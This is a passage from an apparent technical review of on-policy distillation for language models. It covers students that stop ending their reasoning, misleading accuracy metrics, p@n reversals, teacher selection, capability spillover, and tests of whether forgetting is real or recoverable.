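The clearest exception is the 4B student on AIME 2026, the hardest of the three tests. Before distillation it solved 12 of the 30 problems at least once in 48 attempts, and afterwards it solved 21. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 4 to 14 problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gain doesn't prove that the student learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 38% chance of solving it at least once in 48 attempts, and if its chance per attempt rises to 5%, its chance of solving it at least once rises to 91%.

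### Why the students no longer stopped

In thinking mode, a model writes a closing marker to end its reasoning, then gives its answer. At the start of distillation, the 4B student closed its reasoning in 62% of training responses. This rate collapsed at step 6 and averaged 21% over steps 6 to 10. The smaller students fell even lower, to 13% and 11%. Also at step 6, the median response reached the 7,168-token limit. The closing rate collapsed at the same step in repeat runs and for the finished 0.6B model that Qwen released, although that model later recovered part of the loss. Students in non-thinking mode continued to stop almost every time.

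In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student wrote, which helps explain why the students didn't recover. When a student closed its reasoning, the teacher usually gave the closing marker a high probability (median 0.98 for the 4B student and 0.67 for the 0.6B), so those stops received little or no penalty. When a response ran to the limit, the student had never written the marker, so there was no stop to reward.

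The teacher would rarely have stopped in those responses either. In a typical one, its probability of closing the reasoning was about one in ten million or less, even at the position where that probability was highest. The probability exceeded 10% somewhere in seven of the 1.7B student's 40 unfinished responses, one of the 0.6B student's 23 and none of the 4B student's 36.

The stops that survived training were mostly those that came with a correct answer. The researchers showed this with the released 0.6B model:

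| Responses | Stopped, answer right | Stopped, answer wrong | Didn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Expected if responses only got longer | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| After 20 steps | 31% | 13% | 56% |

The middle row shows the result of lengthening every original response by the same factor until the share that fit within the limit matched the share that stopped after distillation. Lengthening removes both right and wrong stops, whereas distillation kept the right ones and removed about three quarters of the wrong ones.

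Removing wrong stops would help if the student replaced them with right ones, but a weak student starts with few right stops. The results for the students that began with the outside solutions show how much this matters.

| Student | Stops with a right answer, steps 1–4 | Responses that stopped, steps 1–4 | Responses that stopped, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 52% | 65% | 23% |
| 1.7B | 13% | 46% | 6% |
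| 0.6B | 4% | 61% | 2% |

The 0.6B student initially stopped almost as often as the 4B student, but nearly always with a wrong answer. It ended up hardly stopping at all.

The students still seem able to use the marker. When the researchers gave the released 0.6B model a text up to the point where the model had originally ended it, the marker was the most likely next token both before and after distillation. Distillation therefore more likely changed the reasoning that leads up to a stop, so that the student no longer reaches points where it would write the marker.

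A simpler fault can look much the same. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes students and teachers that use different tokens to end a response. The teacher gives the student's token a low probability, so the student learns not to end its responses. Treating the two tokens as a single action when computing the probabilities brought response lengths back to normal. Accepting either token during generation did not fix the problem, because training still suppressed the student's own token. A developer whose student stops ending its responses should check for this mismatch first.

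### How the score misleads

In thinking mode, the 1.7B student's answers became more accurate, but the share of rollouts with an answer fell by 14.5 points. Its average p@1 over the three tests rose by 3.4 points, compared with 14.6 in non-thinking mode. A developer who saw only p@1 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the student had learned little mathematics from the stronger thinking teacher, and might try easier problems or a different teacher. More training on the same mathematics wouldn't necessarily increase the share of rollouts with an answer.

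Some unfinished rollouts contained the right answer. The researchers searched them for the correct value, using only problems whose answer was a number of at least three digits that didn't appear in the question. They found it in 21% of the 4B student's unfinished rollouts, 30% of the 1.7B's and 24% of the 0.6B's. To estimate how often a number turns up by chance, they also searched for the answer to a different problem, which appeared in 4 to 5%. The correct value typically first appeared within roughly the first fifth of the text, and the student then wrote more than 20,000 further characters.

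But a model can write the right number without solving the problem. To test how much the missing stop mattered, the researchers took unfinished rollouts from the released 0.6B model after 20 steps of distillation, added the closing marker, and let the model answer. It got only 10% right overall, including 8 of 22 on problems it had solved in at least three of four attempts before distillation and about 5% on problems it had never solved. The model's failure to stop therefore explains some of its wrong answers, mostly on problems within its ability.

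The 1.7B student that began with the teacher's long solutions shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It never finished a test rollout, but it boxed an average of 185 answers in each one. Its p@1 was 39% under lenient scoring, 25% when only the last boxed answer counted, and zero under a strict rule that also required the student to finish.

Developers can avoid these mistakes by recording four numbers at each checkpoint: how often the student finishes, how often it marks an answer, how accurate those answers are, and how often it reaches the length limit. All four come from rollouts that the monitoring suite already generates, and they depend on the length limit. Late in training, the 4B student closed only 23% of its responses within 7,168 tokens. It finished an average of 72% of its rollouts across the three final tests, two of which allowed 30,720 tokens.

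Reasoning can also grow longer without getting stuck. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), which studies agents that reason before each action, the number of tokens on which teacher and student almost agreed rose from 157 to 271 per turn, while the number of other tokens stayed near 100. The extra text therefore got almost no correction from the teacher. The teacher may also have contributed to the growth, because when given part of the student's reasoning, it became about twice as likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm".

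### Does distillation add new abilities?

Developers disagree about whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Much of the debate concerns p@n for large $n$, the share of problems the student solves at least once in many attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, p@1 should rise, but p@n for large $n$ should stay about the same.

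The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides the best-known evidence for new abilities. It describes training Qwen3-8B first on text from a teacher, then with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation.

| Further training | AIME 2024 p@1 (p@64) | AIME 2025 p@1 (p@64) | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 61.3 | 17,920 |
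| On-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 63.3 | 1,800 |

In the table, distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time, which is strong evidence that it is efficient. It also raised p@64, which reinforcement learning did not, but only by about 3.3 points, or one extra problem in each 30-problem contest. That is weak evidence that distillation lets a student solve new kinds of problems.

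*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared students before and after distillation in eight student-teacher pairs, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight. With the largest number of attempts, three of the four mathematics students scored 2.5 to 7.9 points lower than before distillation, and the fourth scored 4.3 points higher. The two students trained on code improved by 7.2 and 17.8 points, and the two trained on factual questions improved by 8.5 and 8.9 points.

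A student can improve at one attempt and get worse at many because the two scores give different weight to different problems. If the student has a chance $x$ of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-x)^n$. A small change $\Delta x$ changes this by about

$$n(1-x)^{n-1}\,\Delta x.$$

With one attempt, every problem has the same weight. With many, nearly all the weight falls on problems that the student rarely solves. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem:

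| | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within 500 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 50% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Hard problem | 0.5% → 0.1% | 92% → 39% |
| Average | 25% → 40% | 96% → 70% |

The reversal comes from a large gain on one problem and a tiny loss on the other. No single problem gets easier at one attempt and harder at 500. Ge and colleagues prove that the reversal can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem, because an update that helps with one problem can hurt another.

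However, the losses at 1,024 attempts may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Real students don't guess uniformly, but if the starting student's wrong answers are more varied than the distilled student's, it will be right by accident more often. Guessing helps far less on code, where a program has to pass tests, and in both code pairs the distilled student solved more problems at every number of attempts. Short factual answers are easier to guess, and single-attempt accuracy on those questions rose by only about one point, so the larger gains with many attempts may come from more varied guesses.

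The reversal can appear early enough to affect decisions during training. In one mathematics pair, by step 80 the student's p@1 on AIME 2026 had risen 3.1 points from its starting level, while its p@1024 had fallen 10 points. Testing with 1,024 attempts at every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, but a developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best, or to continue with reinforcement learning, can run this test at a few checkpoints.

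Ge and colleagues also propose a way to choose between two teachers before training. They take rollouts from the starting student and measure how strongly each teacher prefers the correct ones to the wrong ones, giving hard problems more weight when $n$ is large. This measure picked the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons. The comparisons covered only four pairs of teachers, so the success rate with new teachers is less certain than it would be from 177 independent comparisons.

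### Improving without a teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, test whether the student needs the teacher's scores to improve. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking turned off, on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They then limited training to the 20% of tokens that the student considered least likely and gave each a fixed score of −0.5 instead of the teacher's score. The student improved about as much as it had with the teacher's scores. With a fixed score of +0.2, it produced garbled text within about 40 steps.

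Ding and Zhang conclude that much of the benefit comes from making the student's unlikely tokens even less likely. Sampling one of these tokens can send a long solution in the wrong direction, so removing them helps whether or not a teacher identifies them. They then developed a version, still with no teacher, that penalises a token more when the student is uncertain about what to write. The table shows averages over three mathematics competitions.

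| Qwen3-1.7B | p@1 | p@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, thinking off | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 22.2 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Ding and Zhang's method | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Start, thinking on | 35.2 | 71.1 |

Distillation clearly raised p@32, but so did training without a teacher. In the last row, the untrained model already scored 35.2% with thinking on, almost the same as the best trained version with thinking off. During training, the student's responses grew to about 12,000 tokens. So training, with or without a teacher, probably returned it to long reasoning it had already learned. In a case like this, even a large rise in p@n doesn't show that the student gained a new ability. A developer can check for this by testing the starting student with thinking on and off.

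Ding and Zhang also argue that the teacher's scores are unreliable. The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave the answer tokens a positive score 41% of the time when the student's final answer was wrong. This measure may exaggerate the problem because, as in the ice cube example, the teacher may already have penalised the mistakes that led to the wrong answer.

Their result doesn't extend to skills the student lacks. In Tang and Yang's experiment, students learned to solve branching trees only from teachers that had the skill. A teacher therefore seems to matter more when the student has to learn a new procedure than when it can already do the task in some setting.

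### What makes a teacher useful

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher should reason in similar ways, and the teacher should have learned something the student's training didn't include. A teacher with a higher test score than the student doesn't necessarily meet either condition.

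Similarity here is the overlap between the tokens that the teacher and the student rank as most likely at the same point in the student's text. In one successful run, this overlap rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. If the overlap is low at the start, training the student on the teacher's text first can raise it. A 1.7-billion-parameter student that first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's responses did better throughout on-policy distillation than one that skipped this step.

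To test the other condition, they used two teachers with the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, and the other was a copy of the student after extra reinforcement learning. The larger teacher scored slightly higher on mathematics, but the student learned nothing useful from it. The student closed more than 80% of the gap when it learned from the smaller teacher.

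In the reverse experiment, the student was the small model with extra reinforcement learning, and the teacher was its own earlier version. The student lost almost all its gains from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Distillation had pulled the student towards the older series' way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's score.

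These results are for single attempts. Ge and colleagues used the same small student and reinforcement-learned teacher. In their study, p@1 rose by 15.3 points, while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 87.5% to 85.0%. So the student gained from the teacher, but the gain may have been in how reliably it reached solutions it could already find.

Such a teacher doesn't seem to help its student by passing on correct solutions. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the comparison with separate sets of training problems. The teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its student even on problems the teacher got wrong, while the teacher that had followed the student's training recipe didn't help even on problems it got right. Choosing a teacher by its accuracy on the training prompts would therefore have been a mistake.

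The check based on token scores can also miss a bad teacher. Given one correct and one wrong response, Li and colleagues' unsuccessful 7-billion-parameter teacher gave the correct one the higher average score about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the successful teacher did. Wang and colleagues' worst teacher gave higher scores to the student's wrong answers than to its correct ones, which is a warning sign. But because a teacher that scores correct answers higher may still fail, a short trial run that tracks the overlap is a useful extra check.

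Even a good teacher becomes less useful as the student's response gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off long student responses at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Students did best when training responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. At the 15,000-token limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of responses, then at earlier positions. A developer can look for this by plotting the student's uncertainty at each position as well as its average uncertainty.

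### When the teacher can see the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra material in its prompt. This worked well for teaching facts about recent disasters, but it can weaken long reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full worked solution to each mathematics problem. All five thinking models that they trained this way got worse, and their average scores over three competitions fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

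They used Qwen3-1.7B to find out whether the cause was the solution or on-policy distillation itself.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution in its prompt | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student with the solution in its prompt | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped the student when the teacher was not given the solution, but giving the same teacher the solution harmed the student. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full working.

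A developer who tested with a short length limit could miss the harm. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the starting models or better, because they had learned to reason more briefly. With limits of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they matched the starting models or fell behind, because they gained less from the extra tokens.

A teacher that is given the solution has less need to check its work, and this affects how it scores words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kaur and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter teacher score the same student responses with and without the solution. The teacher tended to give these words positive scores without the solution but negative scores with it, even in a response that went on to reach the right answer. The student wrote "wait" 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.8 times after training with the teacher that lacked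 the solution, and 2.5 times after training with the teacher that had it.

This pattern doesn't prove that less self-correction caused the lower accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim that it does. The results in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) are another reason for caution. In its experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation made responses longer. Average accuracy on four competitions was 34.0% before self-distillation. It rose to 38.1% with training responses of 256 tokens but fell to 32.7% with training responses of 2,048 tokens.

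*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes changing the teacher's internal activations to make it favour reconsideration again. The resulting students reconsidered about as often as the original model and were more accurate than students of an unmodified teacher. But the intervention also corrected a fault in which students justified steps by citing a solution they couldn't see, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reconsideration alone.

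## How training one capability changes the others

A student uses the same parameters to do mathematics, write code, follow instructions and recall facts, so training one of these capabilities changes the others. Researchers call this spillover. It can be a gain or a loss, and a developer will only see it by testing capabilities that the training didn't target.

### The capability transfer matrix

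Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, record spillover in a capability transfer matrix. To fill in row $i$, the developer spends the whole training budget $B$ on capability $i$ and then tests the student on every capability. If $S_0$ is the starting student and $S_{i,B}$ the trained one, the entry for capability $j$ is the change in its score:

$$T_{ij}(B) = s_j(S_{i,B}) - s_j(S_0).$$

In a matrix with a row for each capability trained and a column for each capability tested, the diagonal entries are gains on the target and the others are spillover. The results for Li and colleagues' mathematics student, which got better at mathematics and worse at code at the longer answer limit, form one row. A full matrix requires a separate training run for each capability, but a developer with a single target needs only one row.

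Cheng and colleagues distilled Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied eight capabilities: general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, tool use, long texts, instruction following and multilingual ability. They trained the student on one capability at a time, using 20, 80 or 150 million tokens. The training prompts and test questions were different but came from the same benchmarks, so the target capability may have improved more than it would have with other prompts.

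With 20 million tokens, most changes outside the target were small and scattered. With 150 million, the targets improved more, but some other capabilities clearly got worse. The capabilities that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million, while the harm to other capabilities kept growing.

At 150 million tokens, training on a single capability raised the target by 4.79 points on average and lowered the others by 1.57. If the second figure is an average over the seven other capabilities, they lost 11 points in total, more than twice what the target gained. That is a bad result for a general assistant, but it may be acceptable for a product that only writes code. A method that moved the budget between capabilities during training raised the target by the same amount and lowered the others by only 0.38.

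The direction of these results is more certain than their size. With the strongest single-capability method, instruction following alone rose from 49.2 to 72.6 at 150 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 4.79. Returns also diminished in that example, with the first 20 million tokens adding 0.25 points per million and the next 130 million adding 0.14.

Some spillover appears because benchmarks for different abilities test the same skill. MGSM, one of the two multilingual benchmarks, consists of school mathematics problems in several languages, so a student that gets better at mathematics will probably score higher on it without learning anything about languages. A developer should check for this overlap before reading an entry as transfer between two abilities.

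Cheng and colleagues explain spillover with a calculation for one small training step. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the score on capability $j$, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that score fastest. Let $d_i$ be the step that training on capability $i$ produces. If a share $w_i$ of the training goes to each capability, then

$$\Delta s_j \approx \sum_i w_i\, (g_j \cdot d_i).$$

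The product $g_j \cdot d_i$ is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. It is negative if training on $i$ moves the student against the direction that helps $j$. The formula also means that the effect of a mixture is the weighted average of the effects of its parts. If mathematics training lowers the code score by 2 points and code training raises it by 6, an equal mixture should raise it by about 2.

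This works only for small steps, because both directions change as the student changes. A matrix measured early in training can therefore be wrong later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that went through several stages of reinforcement learning. Its scores in different benchmark categories fluctuated noticeably, and the main trade-offs differed from one stage to the next. The developers added a distillation stage to rebalance the scores.

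### Learning company documents

Thinking Machines Lab measured a large spillover with just two tests. The lab wanted an assistant that knew the lab's internal documents and still followed instructions. One test consisted of questions about the documents. The other was IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
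|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone raised recall by 25 points and lowered instruction following by 40. Mixing in chat data prevented most of that loss but reduced the gain in recall. In the last step, which used no documents, the model wrote answers to general chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B scored every token.

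The final IFEval score is 2 points below the original. IFEval has 541 prompts, so by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. The remaining 2-point loss could therefore be chance, though the 40-point drop is too large to be.

The training method caused part of the drop, in addition to the documents. No mixture kept the original IFEval score, not even one with 100% chat data, which consisted of answers Qwen3-8B itself had written before the training. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B's score fell when it was trained on its own answers at every practical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step).

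Thinking Machines Lab suggests this happens because any finite batch of answers differs by chance from the model's real probabilities, so training on the batch moves the model slightly. The remaining answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the training gradually becomes off-policy. A developer can measure this part of the loss by training a copy of the starting student on its own answers, with the same settings as the real run.

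Within a run, the IFEval score fell, flattened and then slowly rose as the learning rate decreased towards the end, though it never fully recovered. A test in the middle of the run would therefore have overstated the final drop. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, did not prevent the drop, and the model also learned less about the documents.

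### How the teacher's own training affects spillover

On-policy distillation repaired most of the damage in that experiment, but it can also cause damage. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and seven others covering common sense, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A base model has had only its initial training on text.

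They compared several kinds of teacher, including a copy of the student trained on written solutions, a copy trained with reinforcement learning, and a larger base model. All the distilled students trained on their own rollouts with reverse KL. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over two runs. Its last two columns show how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their starting point, measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence and multiplied by 100.

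| Training | Mathematics, points | Seven other tests, points | Shift on mathematics text | Shift on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | +16.00 | −2.83 | 6.92 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.07 | +0.75 | 3.46 | 0.23 |
| Distillation from the copy trained on written solutions | +13.02 | −4.14 | 6.67 | 2.57 |
| Distillation from the copy trained with reinforcement learning | +14.16 | +0.75 | 3.79 | 0.28 |
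| Distillation from Qwen3-14B-Base | +0.24 | −1.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The two distilled students in the third and fourth rows gained similar amounts in mathematics, but one lost 4 points elsewhere and the other lost nothing. They had the same starting point, loss function and prompts, and both trained on text they wrote themselves, so the difference comes from the teachers. Training on its own rollouts did not protect the student that lost points from a teacher that earlier training had already damaged.

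Choosing a teacher with higher scores on the other tests doesn't prevent the loss either. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two different teachers, Qwen3-8B-Base and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had gone through reinforcement learning. The teachers scored about the same in mathematics, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored slightly higher on the other tests (51.37 against 50.06). The student trained with Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.82 to 47.13 on those tests and also got worse at mathematics. The student trained with the reinforcement-learned copy gained 6 points in mathematics and ended at 49.59 on the other tests.

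The researchers suggest that a larger base model used as the teacher differs from the student in mathematics and in many other tasks. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on mathematics problems may therefore also change its predictions on those other tasks. A teacher made by training the student with reinforcement learning differs from the original student mainly in the behavior that was rewarded.

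Developers can use the shift in probabilities as a simple warning sign that requires no answer key. They run the starting student and the current checkpoint over the same fixed passages and compare the two models' next-token probabilities. Across checkpoints and methods, larger shifts on text from the other tests were associated with larger losses on those tests, more consistently than shifts on mathematics text were.

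Xu and colleagues also divide the shift on other text by the shift on mathematics text to measure how well a method confines its changes to the target. This ratio alone can mislead. It is 0.99 for the student of Qwen3-14B-Base and 0.39 for the student of the copy trained on written solutions, yet the second student lost four times as much. Its changes were better confined but far larger. The shift on other text is a better predictor of losses than the ratio.

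### The teacher's text or the student's own

Several studies report that students forget less when they train on their own text (on-policy). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on code and tested it on instruction following, chat and general knowledge. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than training on the student's own answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned to behave as if it had a safety prompt. The on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher on them than the off-policy student.

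The largest difference appears in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), which merged three specialists into one Qwen3-1.7B student. In one setting, all three specialists were agents, trained for household tasks in a text simulation, shopping on a simulated website and database queries. In the mixed setting, the specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The specialists had either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters.

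The table compares fine-tuning on the teachers' successful rollouts with on-policy distillation. The first number in each cell is the share of the gap closed in the teachers' fields. The second is the average change in points on benchmarks outside those fields.

| Setting | Teachers | Fine-tuning on teacher text | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1.7B | 98.3%, −5.4 | 96.8%, −2.1 |
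| Agent tasks | 8B | 99.3%, −14.8 | 73.3%, −3.3 |
| Mixed | 1.7B | 94.7%, −6.3 | 96.9%, −6.1 |
| Mixed | 8B | 92.5%, −9.2 | 77.4%, −2.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter teachers, the developer has to choose between closing more of the gap and preserving the student's other abilities. Fine-tuning on the agents' text closed nearly the whole gap but lowered performance on everything else by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation lowered it by only 3.3 points but left more than a quarter of the gap open. Reverse KL pushes only weakly on tokens that the student rarely writes, which probably slows its progress towards a very different teacher but also keeps it close to its old behaviour.

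The choice between the two methods matters much less when the teachers are the student's own size. Those teachers started as copies of the student, so it could already produce much of what they wrote, and both methods closed nearly all of the gap. On-policy distillation lost about 3 points less than the other method in the agent setting, but no less in the mixed one. Across four students and both settings, its average advantage outside the teachers' fields was only 1.1 points. With an 8-billion-parameter student, it used 15 to 23 times as much computing time for training.

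These comparisons don't establish whether the source of the training text, teacher or student, causes the difference. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tested this by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student with every combination of teacher or student text, forward or reverse KL, and two learning rates, so each factor could be compared with the others held fixed. It trained on medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles, and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks.

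At the lower learning rate, the average score on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, which was five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the text made little difference at either rate. With forward KL, accuracy on the target tasks was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one, staying between 71% and 73% in every combination.

So some of the forgetting that other studies attribute to the teacher's text may come from larger training steps. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which is fair for comparing target scores, but they used only those scores to choose it. In their main runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter student and teachers of the same size, the learning rate for fine-tuning was at least ten times the rate for on-policy distillation. If the runs with larger teachers had a similar difference,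 it could account for part of the 14.8-point loss.

The controlled study was limited to students with at most 1.5 billion parameters and teachers from the same model family as their students. Its main tasks needed answers of only about 100 tokens, whereas an agent may write thousands.

The evidence on whether forward or reverse KL causes more forgetting is also mixed. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students of two sizes fell below their starting scores on IFEval and a chat benchmark when forward KL replaced reverse KL. In the controlled study, forward and reverse KL caused similar amounts of forgetting.

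A developer can compare two methods by running each at several learning rates and plotting the gain on the target capability against the loss on others. If one method loses less at every level of gain, its advantage comes from the method rather than the learning rate. If the curves overlap, lowering the learning rate gives the same benefit and takes much less compute than generating new rollouts throughout training.

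### Testing whether an ability is really gone

A lower score shows that the student succeeds less often, but not why. The student may have lost the ability, or distillation may have changed how it writes so that it no longer uses an ability it still has.

Some scores are too low to be explained by forgetting. In one of Xie and colleagues' runs, a student was trained to match the 8-billion-parameter agents' full token probabilities on text the agents had written. It then scored 9.8% on GPQA Diamond. Each question has four options, so a student that had forgotten all its science and guessed would score about 25%. The student probably often failed to give an answer the grading program could read. Counting unreadable and unfinished answers is therefore the first check to make, since it needs no further training.

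Distillation can change a student's style a great deal. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* describes a teacher instructed to reason in Spanish. Students switched to Spanish almost completely in three of the four combinations of training text and KL direction, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly stayed with English. A student that has to reason in an unfamiliar way may make new mistakes even if it has forgotten nothing.

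A recovery test can tell these cases apart. The developer takes the damaged student, trains it briefly on data unrelated to the ability in question and tests it again. A good source of data is the starting student's own answers to ordinary chat prompts, which contain its old style but don't teach the missing ability. With $s_0$ for the score before distillation, $s$ for the score after it and $s_r$ for the score after the recovery training,

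$$\text{Share recovered} = \frac{s_r - s}{s_0 - s}.$$

Training a student on another model's chat answers can sharply lower its score on hard mathematics, and a small amount of training on its own earlier chat answers usually restores most of what it lost. If the score falls from 60 to 40 and returns to 56, for example, the student has recovered 80% of the loss. A few chat answers can't teach competition mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived the drop in score.

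The test needs two controls. The developer should give the starting student the same recovery training. If its score rises too, some of the apparent recovery is general improvement. The developer should also retest the capability that distillation was meant to teach. If that score falls back to its level before distillation, the recovery training has undone the distillation.

Thinking Machines Lab's last step works as a recovery test for the company documents. The student's recall of them rose from 36% to 41% during training on chat prompts alone, with a teacher that had never seen the documents. Neither the prompts nor the teacher could have supplied the missing facts, so if the rise isn't chance, the student already had those facts and became better at using them. The recovery in instruction following is harder to interpret, because the student practiced it directly on the chat prompts.

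The developer can use a stricter test for facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) taught a model one set of facts and then another. To check what remained of the first set, the researchers retrained the model on half of that set and tested it on the other half. Because the facts in one half don't reveal those in the other, a model that had lost the first set would score close to zero on the tested half.

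Accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on the second, but in the recovery test it was still close to 100%. By the end of training, accuracy on the ordinary test had risen to about 20%, while recovered accuracy had fallen to 96%. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten and would have thought it was regaining facts when it was slowly losing them.

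In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how both changes can happen at once. They trained a small model on two groups of invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people whose details resembled those of one group. The model's recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly declined.

Early in the new training, the internal representations of all the old facts moved in the same direction, towards the kind of answer the new facts needed. This hid the old answers but left the differences between them mostly intact. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared movement reversed and many old answers came back. But smaller changes to the representations of individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the shared movement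 from the model's representations, the collapse disappeared.

Which kind of loss dominated depended on the new data. When the new people's details resembled those of both old groups, there was a slow, steady decline with no collapse or recovery. These experiments concern facts and ordinary fine-tuning, so the same three phases may not appear when a student distils a reasoning skill. But they do show why one recovery test isn't enough. Repeating the test at several checkpoints distinguishes a hidden ability, whose recovered score stays high, from one that is gradually being lost.

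A failed recovery test is less conclusive than a successful one. If the score stays low, the student may have lost the ability, or the recovery data may have been too limited or too different from the student's old style to restore it. Trying a larger sample, and then some examples of the lost task itself, helps distinguish these explanations. If the student relearns the task much faster than a comparable model that never had the ability, the student probably retained part of it.

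## Changing the training when a test finds a weakness

When a test finds a weakness, developers can change the teacher, the prompts, the weight of each domain in the loss or the order of training. They can make these changes between runs, or a program can make them during a run, based on measurements taken every few steps. The right change depends on why the student is weak, and developers can't tell that from a low score alone.

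### Nemotron 3 Ultra's two rounds of distillation

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this process for a 550-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA first trained the student with reinforcement learning on many types of task at once. As the number of types grew, each training batch contained fewer examples of each. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers separately and distilled them into the student, using reverse KL on the student's own rollouts.

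It then ran a second round. It trained new versions of the teachers for chat, conversational tool use, software engineering and office work, starting from the first round's student. It also added a coding teacher and reused several others, including those for web search and terminal use (working through a computer's command line). The table gives the scores before distillation and after each round.

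| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
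| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
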